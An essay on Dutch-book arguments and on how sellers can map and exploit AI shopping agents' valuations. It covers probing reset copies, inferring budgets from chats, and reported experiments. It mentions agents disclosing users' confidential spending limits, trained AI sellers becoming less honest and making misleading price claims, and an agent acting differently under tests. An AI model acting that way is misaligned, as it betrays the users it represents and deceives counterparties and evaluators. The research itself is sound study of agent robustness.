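Pruss (2014), in *dutch books and probabilistic*, traces the disagreement to two ways of deciding whether to pay $5.50 for a ticket that wins $10. Suppose an incoherent agent assigns probability 0.6 to winning and also 0.6 to losing. The first method values the ticket at 0.6 × $10 = $6, which is more than its price, so the agent buys it. The second weighs the net gain of $4.50 against the net loss of $5.50, which gives 0.6 × $4.50 − 0.6 × $5.50 = −$0.60, so the agent declines. The two methods always agree for a coherent agent, but an incoherent agent can be open to a Dutch book under the first and immune under the second with the same beliefs.

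Hedden also constructs an agent that gives a certainty a probability of only 0.9 and breaks the addition axiom, yet would never accept a full Dutch book. In one possible state of the world, every bet that would lose the agent money is a bet on something to which it gives zero probability, and it refuses all such bets. A Dutch book has to lose money in every state, including that one, so the agent always refuses at least one of its bets.

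Only some agents whose degrees of belief in a statement and its negation don't add up to 1 have this immunity. If the two degrees do add up to 1, the break-even quotient equals the degree of belief, and other errors lose the agent as much as before. For example, an agent still loses the 10 if it believes "rain" to degree 0.3, "snow" to degree 0.2 and "rain or snow" to degree 0.4, and believes their negations to degrees 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6.

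One reply to Hedden is to define degrees of belief by the bets an agent will accept, as de Finetti did, which rules out any gap between belief and price. But this settles only how to use the term "degree of belief". Whatever an agent believes, it loses 20 if it pays 60 for each ticket and nothing if it pays 50. So if a copy says that rain and no rain are each 60% likely, a bookmaker still has to offer the copy tickets at a price to find out whether the bets are profitable.

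### Looking ahead

The money pump assumes that the agent considers one swap at a time. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that sophisticated agents, which think ahead, would foresee a losing sequence of bets and refuse the bets it depends on.

Suppose the agent knows that the trader plans to offer C for A, B for C and A for B, charging 1 for each trade, and will leave at the first refusal. If the agent reached the last offer, it would accept and end with A, 3 poorer. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between keeping C after paying 1 and getting A back after paying 3. It prefers C, so it would refuse. Because the agent foresees this refusal, it accepts the first offer, and the pump fails because the agent ends with C, which it prefers to A even after paying 1.

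The scheme works again if the trader is persistent. Suppose the trader will make exactly three offers, whatever the agent answers, and each time offers the item the agent prefers to the one it holds. The agent will accept the third offer because nothing comes after it. Refusing the second offer would therefore only leave the agent one step earlier in the cycle and 1 richer at the end. It always prefers to be one step further on at a price of 1, so it accepts. The same reasoning applies to the first offer. The agent ends with A and is 3 poorer, even though it foresaw every trade.

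Foresight of this kind therefore protects the agent only if a refusal ends the trading. Refusing the last swap in the cycle doesn't prevent a loss either. After two swaps the agent has paid 2 and holds B, although it could have kept A, which it prefers to B, for free. The agent can avoid a sure loss by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. It then trades A for C but refuses B, because it gave up A and prefers A to B, and it keeps C however often the trader returns. An agent that starts each session afresh can't follow this rule, because it can't remember which options it gave up.

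Hedden holds that requirements of rationality apply to an agent's decisions at a moment, not to sequences of them. On this view, losing money over a series of trades, as in a money pump, doesn't show that the agent's preferences are irrational, though the agent still loses the money. Hedden thinks circular preferences are irrational, but for other reasons.

### Does avoiding a sure loss require maximising expected utility?

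Writers on AI safety have often made the broader claim that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies, plans that some other available plan beats, unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. They have cited "coherence theorems" in support, but according to *There are no coherence theorems*, no theorem establishes this. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as an expected-utility maximiser, but it doesn't cover what an agent will lose by violating those axioms.

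The most important axiom here is completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or to value them exactly equally. Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains. Adding 10 in cash improves the sea holiday, but the agent still has no preference between it and the mountains. No utility function fits these preferences, because the mountains would need the same score as the sea both with the cash and without it. A trader might get this agent to swap the sea holiday with cash for the mountains, and then the mountains for the sea holiday without cash. But if the agent follows the rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up, it will refuse the second swap and avoid the loss without becoming an expected-utility maximiser.

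A similar gap exists for transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. According to the essay, Dutch books rule out only cyclic preferences. An agent with the first two preferences but none between A and C violates transitivity, yet a trader can't charge it for every swap in a round trip.

*There are no coherence theorems* drew sharp objections. One commenter compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem, the most famous of them, do not always hold. The author replied that the claim about dominated strategies was false and that what people called it was unimportant.

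A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, proves that the claim is false in general. In its counterexample, a player can either pick a number from an infinite list or refuse to play. Each number turns out badly in one case and well in all the others. Refusing is not dominated, because any number might be the bad pick. But whatever probabilities the player assigns, some number is so unlikely to turn out badly that picking it has a positive expected value, so no expected-utility maximiser would refuse. The example depends on the list being infinite, so it tells us less about a shopping agent than the holiday example does.

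The commenter is right that the theorems constrain any agent that meets their assumptions, and an agent that will buy or sell any ticket at its own betting quotients needs to obey the probability axioms to avoid a sure loss. But the essay's point is more useful to a trading partner, who earns nothing just by finding that an agent doesn't maximise expected utility. To profit, the partner needs to find prices that add up wrongly or a cycle of trades the agent will pay to complete.

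### Coherent today and coherent tomorrow

An agent whose quotients are coherent at every moment can still lose for certain if it changes them in the wrong way. Christensen describes a diner who thinks there is a 0.5 chance that dinner will be at a restaurant called Thong Thai, and a 0.9 chance of enjoying dinner if it is. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, a diner who learns only that dinner is at Thong Thai should become 0.9 confident of enjoying it, but this diner will become only 0.8 confident.

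Knowing this, a bookmaker offers the diner two bets before the diner learns where dinner will be. On the first, the diner wins $10 if dinner is at Thong Thai and enjoyable, and loses $90 if it is there and not enjoyable. The bet is called off if dinner is elsewhere. On the second, the diner wins $5 if dinner is at Thong Thai and loses $5 if it is not. If the diner learns that dinner is at Thong Thai, the bookmaker offers a third bet, on which the diner wins $80 if dinner is not enjoyable and loses $20 if it is. Each bet is exactly fair by the diner's beliefs at the time.

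| What happens | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner elsewhere | 0 | −5 | Not offered | −5 |
| Thong Thai, enjoyable | +10 | +5 | −20 | −5 |
| Thong Thai, not enjoyable | −90 | +5 | +80 | −5 |

The bookmaker would have to guess how news will change a human diner's mind, but could give the news to a copy of an AI agent and see what the copy then pays. Christensen points out that the loss is certain only if the diner learns where dinner is and doesn't learn something else that changes the odds. Testing a copy doesn't show what else the real agent will read in the meantime.

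### Two coherent copies with different prices

In a 1991 article, Christensen compared such an agent, before and after its change of mind, to two people who disagree. A bookmaker can make a sure profit from the two together even if each is coherent. Suppose the first has betting quotients of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, and the second has 0.4 and 0.6. The bookmaker sells the first a rain ticket for 60 and the second a no-rain ticket for 60, collecting 120, and pays out 100 whether or not it rains. This is a double-agent Dutch book, and it yields the same profit of 20 as the bets with the single incoherent agent.

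Christensen questioned whether an agent's beliefs at different times have to fit together, comparing them to the beliefs of two people who disagree about the weather. Nobody would call those two people irrational for disagreeing. Neither has accepted a sure loss, though one wins 40 and the other loses 60, a combined loss of 20.

If both are copies of an AI agent spending the same owner's money, the owner loses 20 for certain, even if each copy could pass any test of coherence. Copies can disagree because they have different instructions, have read different news, or run on a language model whose answers vary from run to run. If an owner's copies price the rain ticket anywhere from 55 to 65, a bookmaker can buy it from the copy with the lowest price and sell it to the copy with the highest for a sure profit of 10. Adding copies never narrows the range of prices and may widen it.

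The same thing can happen with goods. If one copy holds A and would pay 1 to swap it for B, and another holds B and would pay 1 to swap it for A, a trader can make both swaps and collect 2. The owner still has one A and one B. In the running example, one copy might sell an item for 90 while another buys an identical one for 100. The owner loses 10, just as if a single agent had bought at 100 and sold back at 90.

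Whether this counts as a loss depends on whose money the copies are spending. A company may run copies for thousands of separate users who value things differently. A trader who buys from one user's agent for 90 and sells to another's for 100 is acting as an ordinary merchant, and neither user is necessarily worse off.

If copies of an agent share one budget, their owner can have them all quote prices from a single coherent list, which removes the differences between their prices. But anyone who learns one copy's prices then knows the prices of all the others.

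## What can a seller learn about an AI agent's valuation?

A seller who can query a copy of an agent can find what the agent will pay for one item in only a few questions. The halving method from the running example, called bisection, narrows a range of $128 to $1 in seven questions. No method can guarantee the same result in six, because six yes-or-no answers have only 64 possible combinations, too few to distinguish 128 one-dollar ranges. Finding the valuation to the nearest cent takes 14 questions.

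Bisection finds the highest price the copy accepts. This price is the copy's valuation only if its rule is to buy whenever the price is no higher than its valuation.

The method also relies on the agent having a single cut-off price. An agent that accepts $90 but refuses $85, perhaps because it favours round numbers, has more than one cut-off. The seller would have to try all 128 whole-dollar prices to find them. A coherent agent that wants to keep its money never behaves like this, so the seller can learn its cut-off more easily.

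### How structure shortens the search

Coherence saves the seller more questions when there are several goods. If the agent's preferences over 20 goods could contain cycles, the seller would have to ask about all 190 pairs to know which swaps it would accept. If the preferences form a consistent ranking, 62 well-chosen comparisons are enough to sort the goods, and the rest follow by transitivity. With an incoherent agent, however, the 128 extra questions may reveal a cycle of swaps that the seller can charge for.

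The seller saves even more questions if the agent values every bundle at the sum of its parts. With 20 goods, the seller then needs only 20 numbers to work out the agent's valuation of any bundle, which takes about 140 questions at seven per number. Without such structure, the seller would need more than a million questions even at one per bundle, because 20 goods make 1,048,575 possible bundles.

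A coherent agent can value a bundle at more or less than the sum of its parts. It may value a left shoe and a right shoe at nothing separately and at 100 together, and a single utility function can give every bundle an unrelated value. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) constructs a case in which one bundle containing half the goods is special, and finding it requires querying a buyer's valuations for almost every bundle of that size. With 20 goods, that means 184,755 queries. Even when values add up, the number of queries grows with the number of goods. *Simplicity in Auctions Revisited* (2022) proves that finding the least valuable of 20 goods takes at least 19 queries, each of which returns the exact value of a bundle.

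Language models' preferences seem regular enough for a seller to estimate many valuations from a few numbers. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in price and six features, such as the view and access to a club lounge. They fitted a formula that adds up a separate value for each feature. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fit was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the formula put club access at 849 Hong Kong dollars a night and a harbour view at 264. Together, the feature values imply a value for any of the 480 possible rooms. The fit was 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B. Smaller models gave unusable results. Some always chose the first room listed, and some appeared to prefer higher prices.

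More capable models tend to be more coherent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a single utility function fits larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices, and that the probability of a preference cycle falls below 1% in the largest models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the same link in models' choices among real-world tasks, though it cites another study that found only moderate coherence.

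An agent's choices between outcomes may not predict what it does in other situations. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. They fitted one ranking of outcomes for each model and topic, and these rankings predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them. They then promised the models high-ranked or low-ranked outcomes as rewards for good writing. Judges preferred the writing done for the higher-ranked reward 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A seller would therefore do better to test a copy of the agent with offers like the real one than to ask it which outcomes it prefers.

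### Answers that vary

Bisection is unreliable when the copy's answers are partly random, because one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all seven are right only 48% of the time. Asking each question seven times and taking the majority answer raises this to 98% but takes 49 questions.

In practice, an agent is most likely to answer inconsistently at prices close to its valuation, where the seller most needs a clear answer. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) describes a bisection method for buyers whose answers are random. The seller repeats each step until they can detect a given difference in how often the buyers accept. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many repetitions.

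Some of this randomness comes from how language models pick their words. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) says that setting the temperature to zero reduces it but doesn't make repeat testing unnecessary. The paper also lists rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic and unannounced model updates as causes of variation. Models can also overlook small price differences. Allouah and colleagues found that when one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

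Repeating a test can't correct for a change in wording. Reusens and colleagues found that rephrasing the question hardly changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's valuations but changed Llama 3.3's a great deal. A more enticing description of the harbour view nearly doubled what Gemini would pay for it and more than quadrupled what the other two models would pay. A valuation is therefore useful only if the test used the same description that the real agent will see.

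If the agent's cut-off itself changes from run to run, the seller can learn from further questions how widely it varies, but not where it will be in the real sale. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere from 90 to 110, the seller in the running example should still charge 90, however many copies the seller has questioned.

### Learning from live sales

A seller without a copy of the agent has to learn its valuation from real purchases, and an agent that expects to return has a reason to mislead the seller. Suppose the agent values the item at 100 and will need it ten times. The seller first asks 80, and plans to charge 95 each for the other nine if the agent buys and 60 each if it refuses. If the agent buys, it gains 20 on the first purchase and 5 on each of the other nine, for a total of 65. If it refuses the first offer, it gains nothing then but 40 on each of the other nine, for a total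 of 360.

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, worked out when this kind of hiding defeats a seller. They had in mind online advertising, where one advertiser may face thousands of price offers a day from the same exchange. In their model, the seller announces a pricing algorithm and the buyer responds in whatever way earns it the most over all the sales. A truthful buyer would accept every price up to its valuation. The seller's loss, which they call strategic regret, is how much less the seller earns than the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer.

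The outcome depends on the buyer's patience. If each sale matters to the buyer only a tenth as much as the one before, refusing the first offer in the example is worth about 4.4 and accepting it about 20.6, so the buyer accepts. Amin and colleagues measure patience by adding up the weights the buyer gives to all the sales, and call the total the buyer's horizon. The horizon is about 10 for a buyer that weights each sale at 0.9 of the one before, and 1,000 for a buyer that weights 1,000 sales equally.

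They prove that when valuations range from 0 to 1 and supply costs nothing, every pricing algorithm has some valuation at which the seller loses at least one twelfth of the buyer's horizon. On a scale from 0 to 120, the seller loses at least 100 in total against the first buyer and 10,000 against the second. The second loss averages at least 10 per sale no matter how many sales there are, so a fully patient buyer can prevent the seller from ever profiting fully from what the seller learns.

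A seller facing an impatient buyer can start at the highest possible price and lower it by a fixed percentage after each refusal. The buyer may hold out for a while, but the seller's average loss per sale tends to zero if the buyer's horizon is short enough compared with the number of sales. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) shows that a seller who offers a menu of contracts instead of a single price can limit the total loss to a fixed multiple of the buyer's horizon. No seller can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

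A truthful buyer reveals far more about its valuation. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) cites a proof that the seller must still lose some revenue with such a buyer, but the bound on that loss grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of sales, which is less than 3 for a million sales.

#### Why a copy has no reason to hide

Amin and colleagues point out that a buyer has no reason to lie when its answer won't affect the prices it faces later. For example, a seller who sets prices at random gets honest answers and soon learns the buyer's valuation, but has to keep pricing at random for the answers to stay honest. Earlier researchers had avoided the problem of buyers lying to influence later prices by assuming a new buyer in every round.

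Offline mapping puts the seller in a similar position with a single agent. The seller resets each copy before it could benefit from a lower price, so the copy gains nothing by refusing a good price. Its answers affect the price the real agent will face, but only an acceptance rule designed with tests in mind would take that into account.

Such a rule would have to refuse good prices in real sales as well, since the agent can't tell a test from a sale.

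### What the copy doesn't know

A copy of the bare model lacks the user's private instructions, which can change a valuation completely. In Reusens and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro valued club access at HK$849 when it had no information about the user. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, the same calculation gave HK$92,562. No room cost more than HK$3,200, so this figure means that price had almost no effect on the model's choices. For a student on a tight budget, the model picked the cheaper room every time.

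A few past purchases can have a similar effect. When the prompt included three earlier choices in which the user took the more expensive room, Llama's valuation of club access rose 6.4-fold, GPT-4o's 8.5-fold and Gemini's 10-fold.

Instructions also affect how an agent bargains. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts and varied how patient the prompts told each side to be. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the two sides split the gains. Each side knew how patient the other was, whereas a real seller would have to guess.

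Some habits carry over from the bare model to the agent. When Allouah and colleagues told shopping agents to ignore where products appeared on the page, the agents' preferences for certain positions hardly weakened.

A seller can give a copy of an AI agent invented instructions to find out what it would pay on behalf of a student or a consultant. The seller then has a valuation for each kind of user, but has to talk to the real agent to learn which kind it represents.

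### Estimating a valuation from conversation

In an experiment published in April 2026, Alavi and Nozari tested how much such a conversation reveals. An AI buyer shopping for wireless headphones talked for up to four turns with an AI sales assistant, which stocked five models priced from $49.99 to $399.99. A separate AI then read the transcript, without seeing the catalogue, and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

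The buyers had valuations of $50, $100, $150, $200, $300 or $500. Half of them were given the figure as a maximum budget and told to keep it strictly confidential. The other half got only a description of the consumer, which mentioned no sum of money. The $50 profile was a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters", and the $500 profile was an audiophile who had spent thousands on equipment at home. The experiment included 60 conversations for each combination of valuation and instruction type, or 720 in total.

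The researchers fitted a straight line to measure how closely the estimates followed the assigned valuations. The slope, which is how much the estimate rises for each extra dollar of valuation, was 1.00 for profiles and 0.21 for confidential budgets. The table gives the average estimates, including those from two further tests.

| Assigned valuation | Profile | Profile, persona cues cut from transcript | Profile written without financial words | Confidential budget |
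|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $142 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $130 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $171 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $215 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $236 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $520 | $222 |
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Average error | $48 | $50 | $58 | $92 |

A buyer with a confidential budget behaved much the same whether it had $50 or $500 to spend. The buyers with profiles behaved as their profiles suggested. The student's agent asked whether going from a $50 pair to a $90 pair made sense, while the audiophile's agent asked about technical specifications and didn't object to the $399.99 model.

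The estimates could have come from stereotypes rather than shopping behaviour, since an agent that says it is buying for a student gives a strong hint about its valuation. Alavi and Nozari therefore had another AI remove every mention of jobs, possessions, lifestyle and finances from the profile transcripts, leaving the questions about products and the reactions to prices. The slope fell only to 0.93. In the other test, they rewrote the profiles without words such as "budget" or "afford" and ran new conversations, and the slope was 0.85. The $50 and $300 profiles accounted for most of the drop.

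These results show that a helpful agent can reveal roughly how much its user would spend without breaking any instruction. They are weaker evidence that a seller could find the user's exact valuation. The experiment covered one product, and Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, so the model reading the transcripts may have been unusually good at interpreting its own behaviour. The researchers also wrote the profiles and assigned each a valuation, but never tested whether the consultant's agent would buy at $200 and refuse at $201. When they wrote three different profiles for a $300 buyer, the average estimates were $290, $386 and $480.

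Most of the $48 average error came from estimates that were too high. All six average profile estimates are above the assigned valuation, by $34 on average, although Alavi and Nozari describe the profile estimates as unbiased. A seller who charged these averages would not sell any pairs.

Accurate estimates also required the prices quoted in the conversations. Without them, the estimates still ranked the six profiles correctly, but the average error rose to $331. This is less of a limitation for a real seller, who knows what the products cost.

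### Combining a map with a conversation

A seller with a copy of the agent could correct the upward bias in advance. The seller would give copies of the agent a range of invented profiles, use bisection to find the highest price each copy accepts, and record a practice conversation with each. Comparing the estimates from these conversations with the highest accepted prices would show how much to lower an estimate from a real conversation. Neither Alavi and Nozari nor Reusens and colleagues tried this, so its usefulness is an inference.

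The published averages give a rough idea of what a correction might be worth. Suppose the six profile buyers are equally common, headphones cost nothing to supply and each agent pays up to its assigned valuation. A seller would earn $100 per buyer by charging the best single price, or $217 by charging each buyer its exact valuation. Charging each buyer 30% less than the average estimate for its profile would lose the $50 buyer but sell to the other five, earning $165 per buyer. This overstates the method's benefit, because it ignores the variation between conversations and picks the discount with hindsight.

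The seller could narrow the range further by haggling. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, none of which knew the other side's limit. The most successful model opened with aggressive offers and then conceded gradually, using the sequence of offers to distinguish between trading partners. Buyers that conceded quickly kept the smallest share of the gain from trade.

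Sellers can also learn to look for hidden budgets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a model to sell to several buyers at once and rewarded it for profit. The model learned to probe buyers about their budgets instead of accepting the highest early bid, and it earned substantially more than leading general-purpose models.

These experiments show that sellers can learn something about an agent's valuation from live offers and from the way it shops. No one has tested whether a map of the model would make live probing much more accurate. The map would probably help least against an agent with a confidential budget and no profile, because that agent's conversation has little variation for the map to explain.

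An imprecise estimate can also make both sides lose the sale, even if the seller means to be generous. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent that promises to leave the buyer a certain share of the value and a buyer's agent that insists on the same share. Suppose the share is 20%. If the seller's agent puts the value at 110 and the buyer's agent, which has more information about its user, puts it at 100, the seller's agent asks 88 and the buyer's agent refuses to pay more than 80.

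The profit a seller gains from a conversation therefore depends on how precise the estimate is. In the running example, if the seller learned only that the agent's valuation was between 80 and 120, with every value equally likely, the best price would still be 80, the same as with no information about the agent.

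## Is knowing the valuation enough to take the gain?

A seller who knows that the agent values the item at 100 still has to get the agent to pay 100. That requires a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the usual account of first-degree price discrimination assumes the seller has the power to make one. Myatt and Rasmusen (2011), in *Posted Prices vs. Haggling*, call this a hidden assumption. Without that power, they argue, the seller gets only part of the gain from trade and may do worse than by charging everyone the same price.

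The argument starts with a seller and a buyer who have no one else to deal with. Most economists would guess that the two split the gain equally. A seller who sets a separate price for each of a thousand buyers is in a thousand such situations at once. If one buyer refuses, the seller loses the profit on that sale, however many other customers there are. This counts against Pigou's view that it is useless for a buyer to hold out against a large seller, who hardly notices one lost sale. His view is more convincing if buyers can see what others pay, because a discount for one would then lead the rest to demand the same.

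### Splitting a known gain

Let λ be the share of the gain that goes to the seller. In the running example, the price is then 40 + 60λ. A take-it-or-leave-it offer corresponds to λ = 1 and a price of 100. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, λ is 0.5, the price is 70 and the agent keeps 30. The agent kept only 20 when the seller knew nothing about it and posted a price of 80, so it does better bargaining with equal power against a fully informed seller.

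The table compares the three ways of selling for buyers with different valuations.

| Buyer's valuation | Posted price of 80 | Known valuation, equal split | Known valuation, take-it-or-leave-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Doesn't buy | Pays 50, keeps 10 | Pays 60, keeps 0 |
| 80 | Pays 80, keeps 0 | Pays 60, keeps 20 | Pays 80, keeps 0 |
| 100 | Pays 80, keeps 20 | Pays 70, keeps 30 | Pays 100, keeps 0 |
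| 120 | Pays 80, keeps 40 | Pays 80, keeps 40 | Pays 120, keeps 0 |
| Seller's average profit per buyer | 13.33 | 13.33 | 26.67 |

With an equal split, no buyer pays more than 80, and the seller earns the same profit as with the posted price. Myatt and Rasmusen prove that these two profits are equal whenever demand is a straight line, as it is here, and each unit costs the same to supply. Knowing the valuations lets the seller make sales that a posted price would lose, but buyers with high valuations bargain their prices down by just enough to cancel the profit from those extra sales.

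The tie depends on those conditions. The posted price earns more if the demand curve bulges outwards. Individual bargaining earns more if the curve bends inwards or if each extra unit costs more to supply than the last. Myatt and Rasmusen conclude that a seller might sometimes want to commit to not knowing individual buyers' valuations, since a posted price leaves nothing to bargain over.

Unequal bargaining power also breaks the tie. Myatt and Rasmusen derive λ from a model in which the two sides take turns to make offers and each loses something by waiting. If the buyer discounts the future at a rate ρ_C and the seller at a rate ρ_M, the seller's share is

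λ = ρ_C / (ρ_C + ρ_M),

so the more impatient side gets less. An agent whose discount rate is twice the seller's pays 80, the same as the posted price. If it is any more impatient than that, the seller's knowledge leaves it worse off.

The model assumes that the agent can make counter-offers and will sometimes refuse a price even though it would rather pay it than go without. A shopping site with fixed prices doesn't allow counter-offers. An agent that buys at any price up to its valuation also gives a seller who knows that valuation the whole gain, whether or not the seller could have held out for it. The agent's acceptance rule matters as much as the seller's knowledge, though whether the agent can profit from committing to a different rule is a separate question.

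### Informed sellers that bargain badly

Language models acting as sellers have done worse when they knew the buyer's valuation than when they didn't. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two copies of the same model haggled over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the price halfway between the two. If they never agreed, both got nothing.

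The researchers tested five models, with 80 negotiations for each combination of model and state of knowledge. An agent that didn't know the other side's limit knew only the range it came from. The table gives the seller's average share of the gain from trade, counting the few failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | Both know both limits | Neither knows the other's limit | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both |
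|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 47% | 29% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 46% | 28% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 51% | 33% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 56% | 41% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43% | 60% | 42% | 64% |

Comparing the second and third columns of percentages is the fairest test of how much knowing the buyer's valuation helps a seller, because the buyer knows equally little in both. Every model's share as seller fell by 15 to 19 percentage points when it learned the buyer's valuation. In the running example, shares of 28% to 42% would mean prices of about 57 to 65, well below an equal split.

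Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side gives way when the side that knows less opens with an extreme offer. The informed sellers did try to mislead. In one negotiation, a seller whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29 called $1.95, about 51% more, a fair price. On this account, such claims are too implausible to move the price, whereas a very low bid contains no claim for the seller to doubt.

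The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since the experiment varied who knew what but not the opening offers. A separate model also rated how readily the uninformed buyers believed what they heard, and on average it rated them slightly more trusting than neutral, which fits the explanation poorly.

A second experiment supports the idea that opening offers matter. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery time and warranty. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A seller who knows that the buyer cares most about the warranty should be able to offer a better one in return for a higher price.

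The sellers conceded without getting much in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average result rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is an ideal contract. The seller's average fell from 0.446 to 0.402, though this change is less certain given the spread of results over 100 negotiations. The failure rate also rose, from 13% to 22%.

The models' written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, but sellers used this knowledge mainly to give buyers what they wanted. The final price was far more closely tied to the first price proposed than to how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then made both sides ask for something with every concession, which made the offers look more strategic but didn't make the deals more efficient.

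### Sellers that hold out

A seller who knows the agent's valuations can use a few lines of code to offer 99 and reject everything else, without needing a language model that haggles well.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested AI agents against a script of this kind. The agents negotiated refunds, bills, deposits and second-hand sales for a simulated user, mostly with institutions such as insurers and refund desks. The script normally conceded gradually, but once an agent stated its user's limit, the script offered exactly that amount and never improved on it.

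Liu scored results from 0 for a deal at the user's limit to 1 for the best deal that a faithful agent could reach. An agent that followed fixed rules and kept the limit secret averaged 0.70. With one added sentence stating the limit, it averaged 0.00. The 0.00 follows directly from how Liu scripted the opponent, which is deliberately harsher than today's language models. It shows how much the user loses from a known limit when the opponent can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The grocery experiment shows how much smaller the loss can be when the opponent haggles.

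Liu also added such a sentence to the opening messages of two small language models. In negotiations where the model reached a deal both with and without the sentence, and hadn't revealed the limit on its own, the sentence lowered the score by 0.30 for one model and 0.32 for the other. These models had a lower score to lose because they already bargained worse than the rule-based agent.

Many agents reveal their limits without any mapping. Liu tested 17 models whose weights anyone can download, and they disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Of the two models at 2%, Gemma-4-26B-A4B was the best agent overall, while Qwen3.5-0.8B accepted deals worse than its user's limit 26% of the time. In one of its few disclosures, Gemma told an internet provider that its client wanted a $165 credit but would file a complaint if offered less than $145, and it got exactly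 $145. Liu tested no leading proprietary models and ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, so stronger agents may disclose their limits less often.

### Training sellers for profit

A model can also learn to use its advantage. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a seller that knew the buyer's valuation, and rewarded it only for its share of the gain. Each training step used 1,024 negotiations. The buyer was always the untrained version of the same model, so the seller practised against the buyer it would later face.

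One training method raised the average price by 35% of the gain from trade and another by 47%. With the second method, the average price was above the buyer's valuation. In the running example, the buyer would pay more than 100, which is a loss even on the no-trade measure.

That result doesn't contradict the proof that a coherent agent cannot end up worse off than if it had not traded, because this buyer was not coherent. It accepted trades that made it worse off. Neither side used step-by-step reasoning. A simple check on the final price would have prevented the loss, but the seller could still have taken nearly all of the gain.

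Training made the sellers less honest as well as more profitable. It worked for buyers too. A trained buyer that knew the seller's limit lowered the price by about 45% of the gain. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, the seller's side gained more, and fewer negotiations ended in a deal.

Other trained sellers have improved without knowing any valuations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, gave a seller three similar products, three possible buyers and seven messages in total. They replaced about half of the opening bids with random low ones to stop the seller from reading a buyer's valuation off its first bid.

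The seller's profit is measured as a share of what it would have made by selling every product at its list price. Training raised this share from 0.184 to 0.425, compared with 0.392 for the best untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is about 50 times larger. The trained seller sold 65% of its products, while GPT-5.4 sold 78% but had a share of 0.315. The trained seller profited by turning down low offers and finding the right buyer for each product.

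In earlier work with a single product, Liu and colleagues attributed the weakness of general-purpose models to training that rewards politeness and cooperation. If they are right, untrained sellers' failure to use what they know gives buyers little lasting protection, because a company that wants a tougher seller can train one. Of the trained sellers described here, only the grocery seller knew the buyer's valuation, and only it pushed the average price above that valuation.

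### Trading for real people

Bargaining skill has also affected prices in a market with real goods. For *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees told a Claude model what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received $100 to spend. Their agents then negotiated over Slack without consulting them. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, it assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same person for $65.

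Participants didn't notice the difference and rated both models' deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction.

No seller in the experiment knew the buyer's valuations, but one came close to knowing what the buyer would pay. The agent buying a folding bicycle had said it could spend up to $100 on the right one, yet the Opus seller asked for $75 and settled for $65. The buyer might not have paid $100 for a bicycle in that condition, but the seller never tried to find out.

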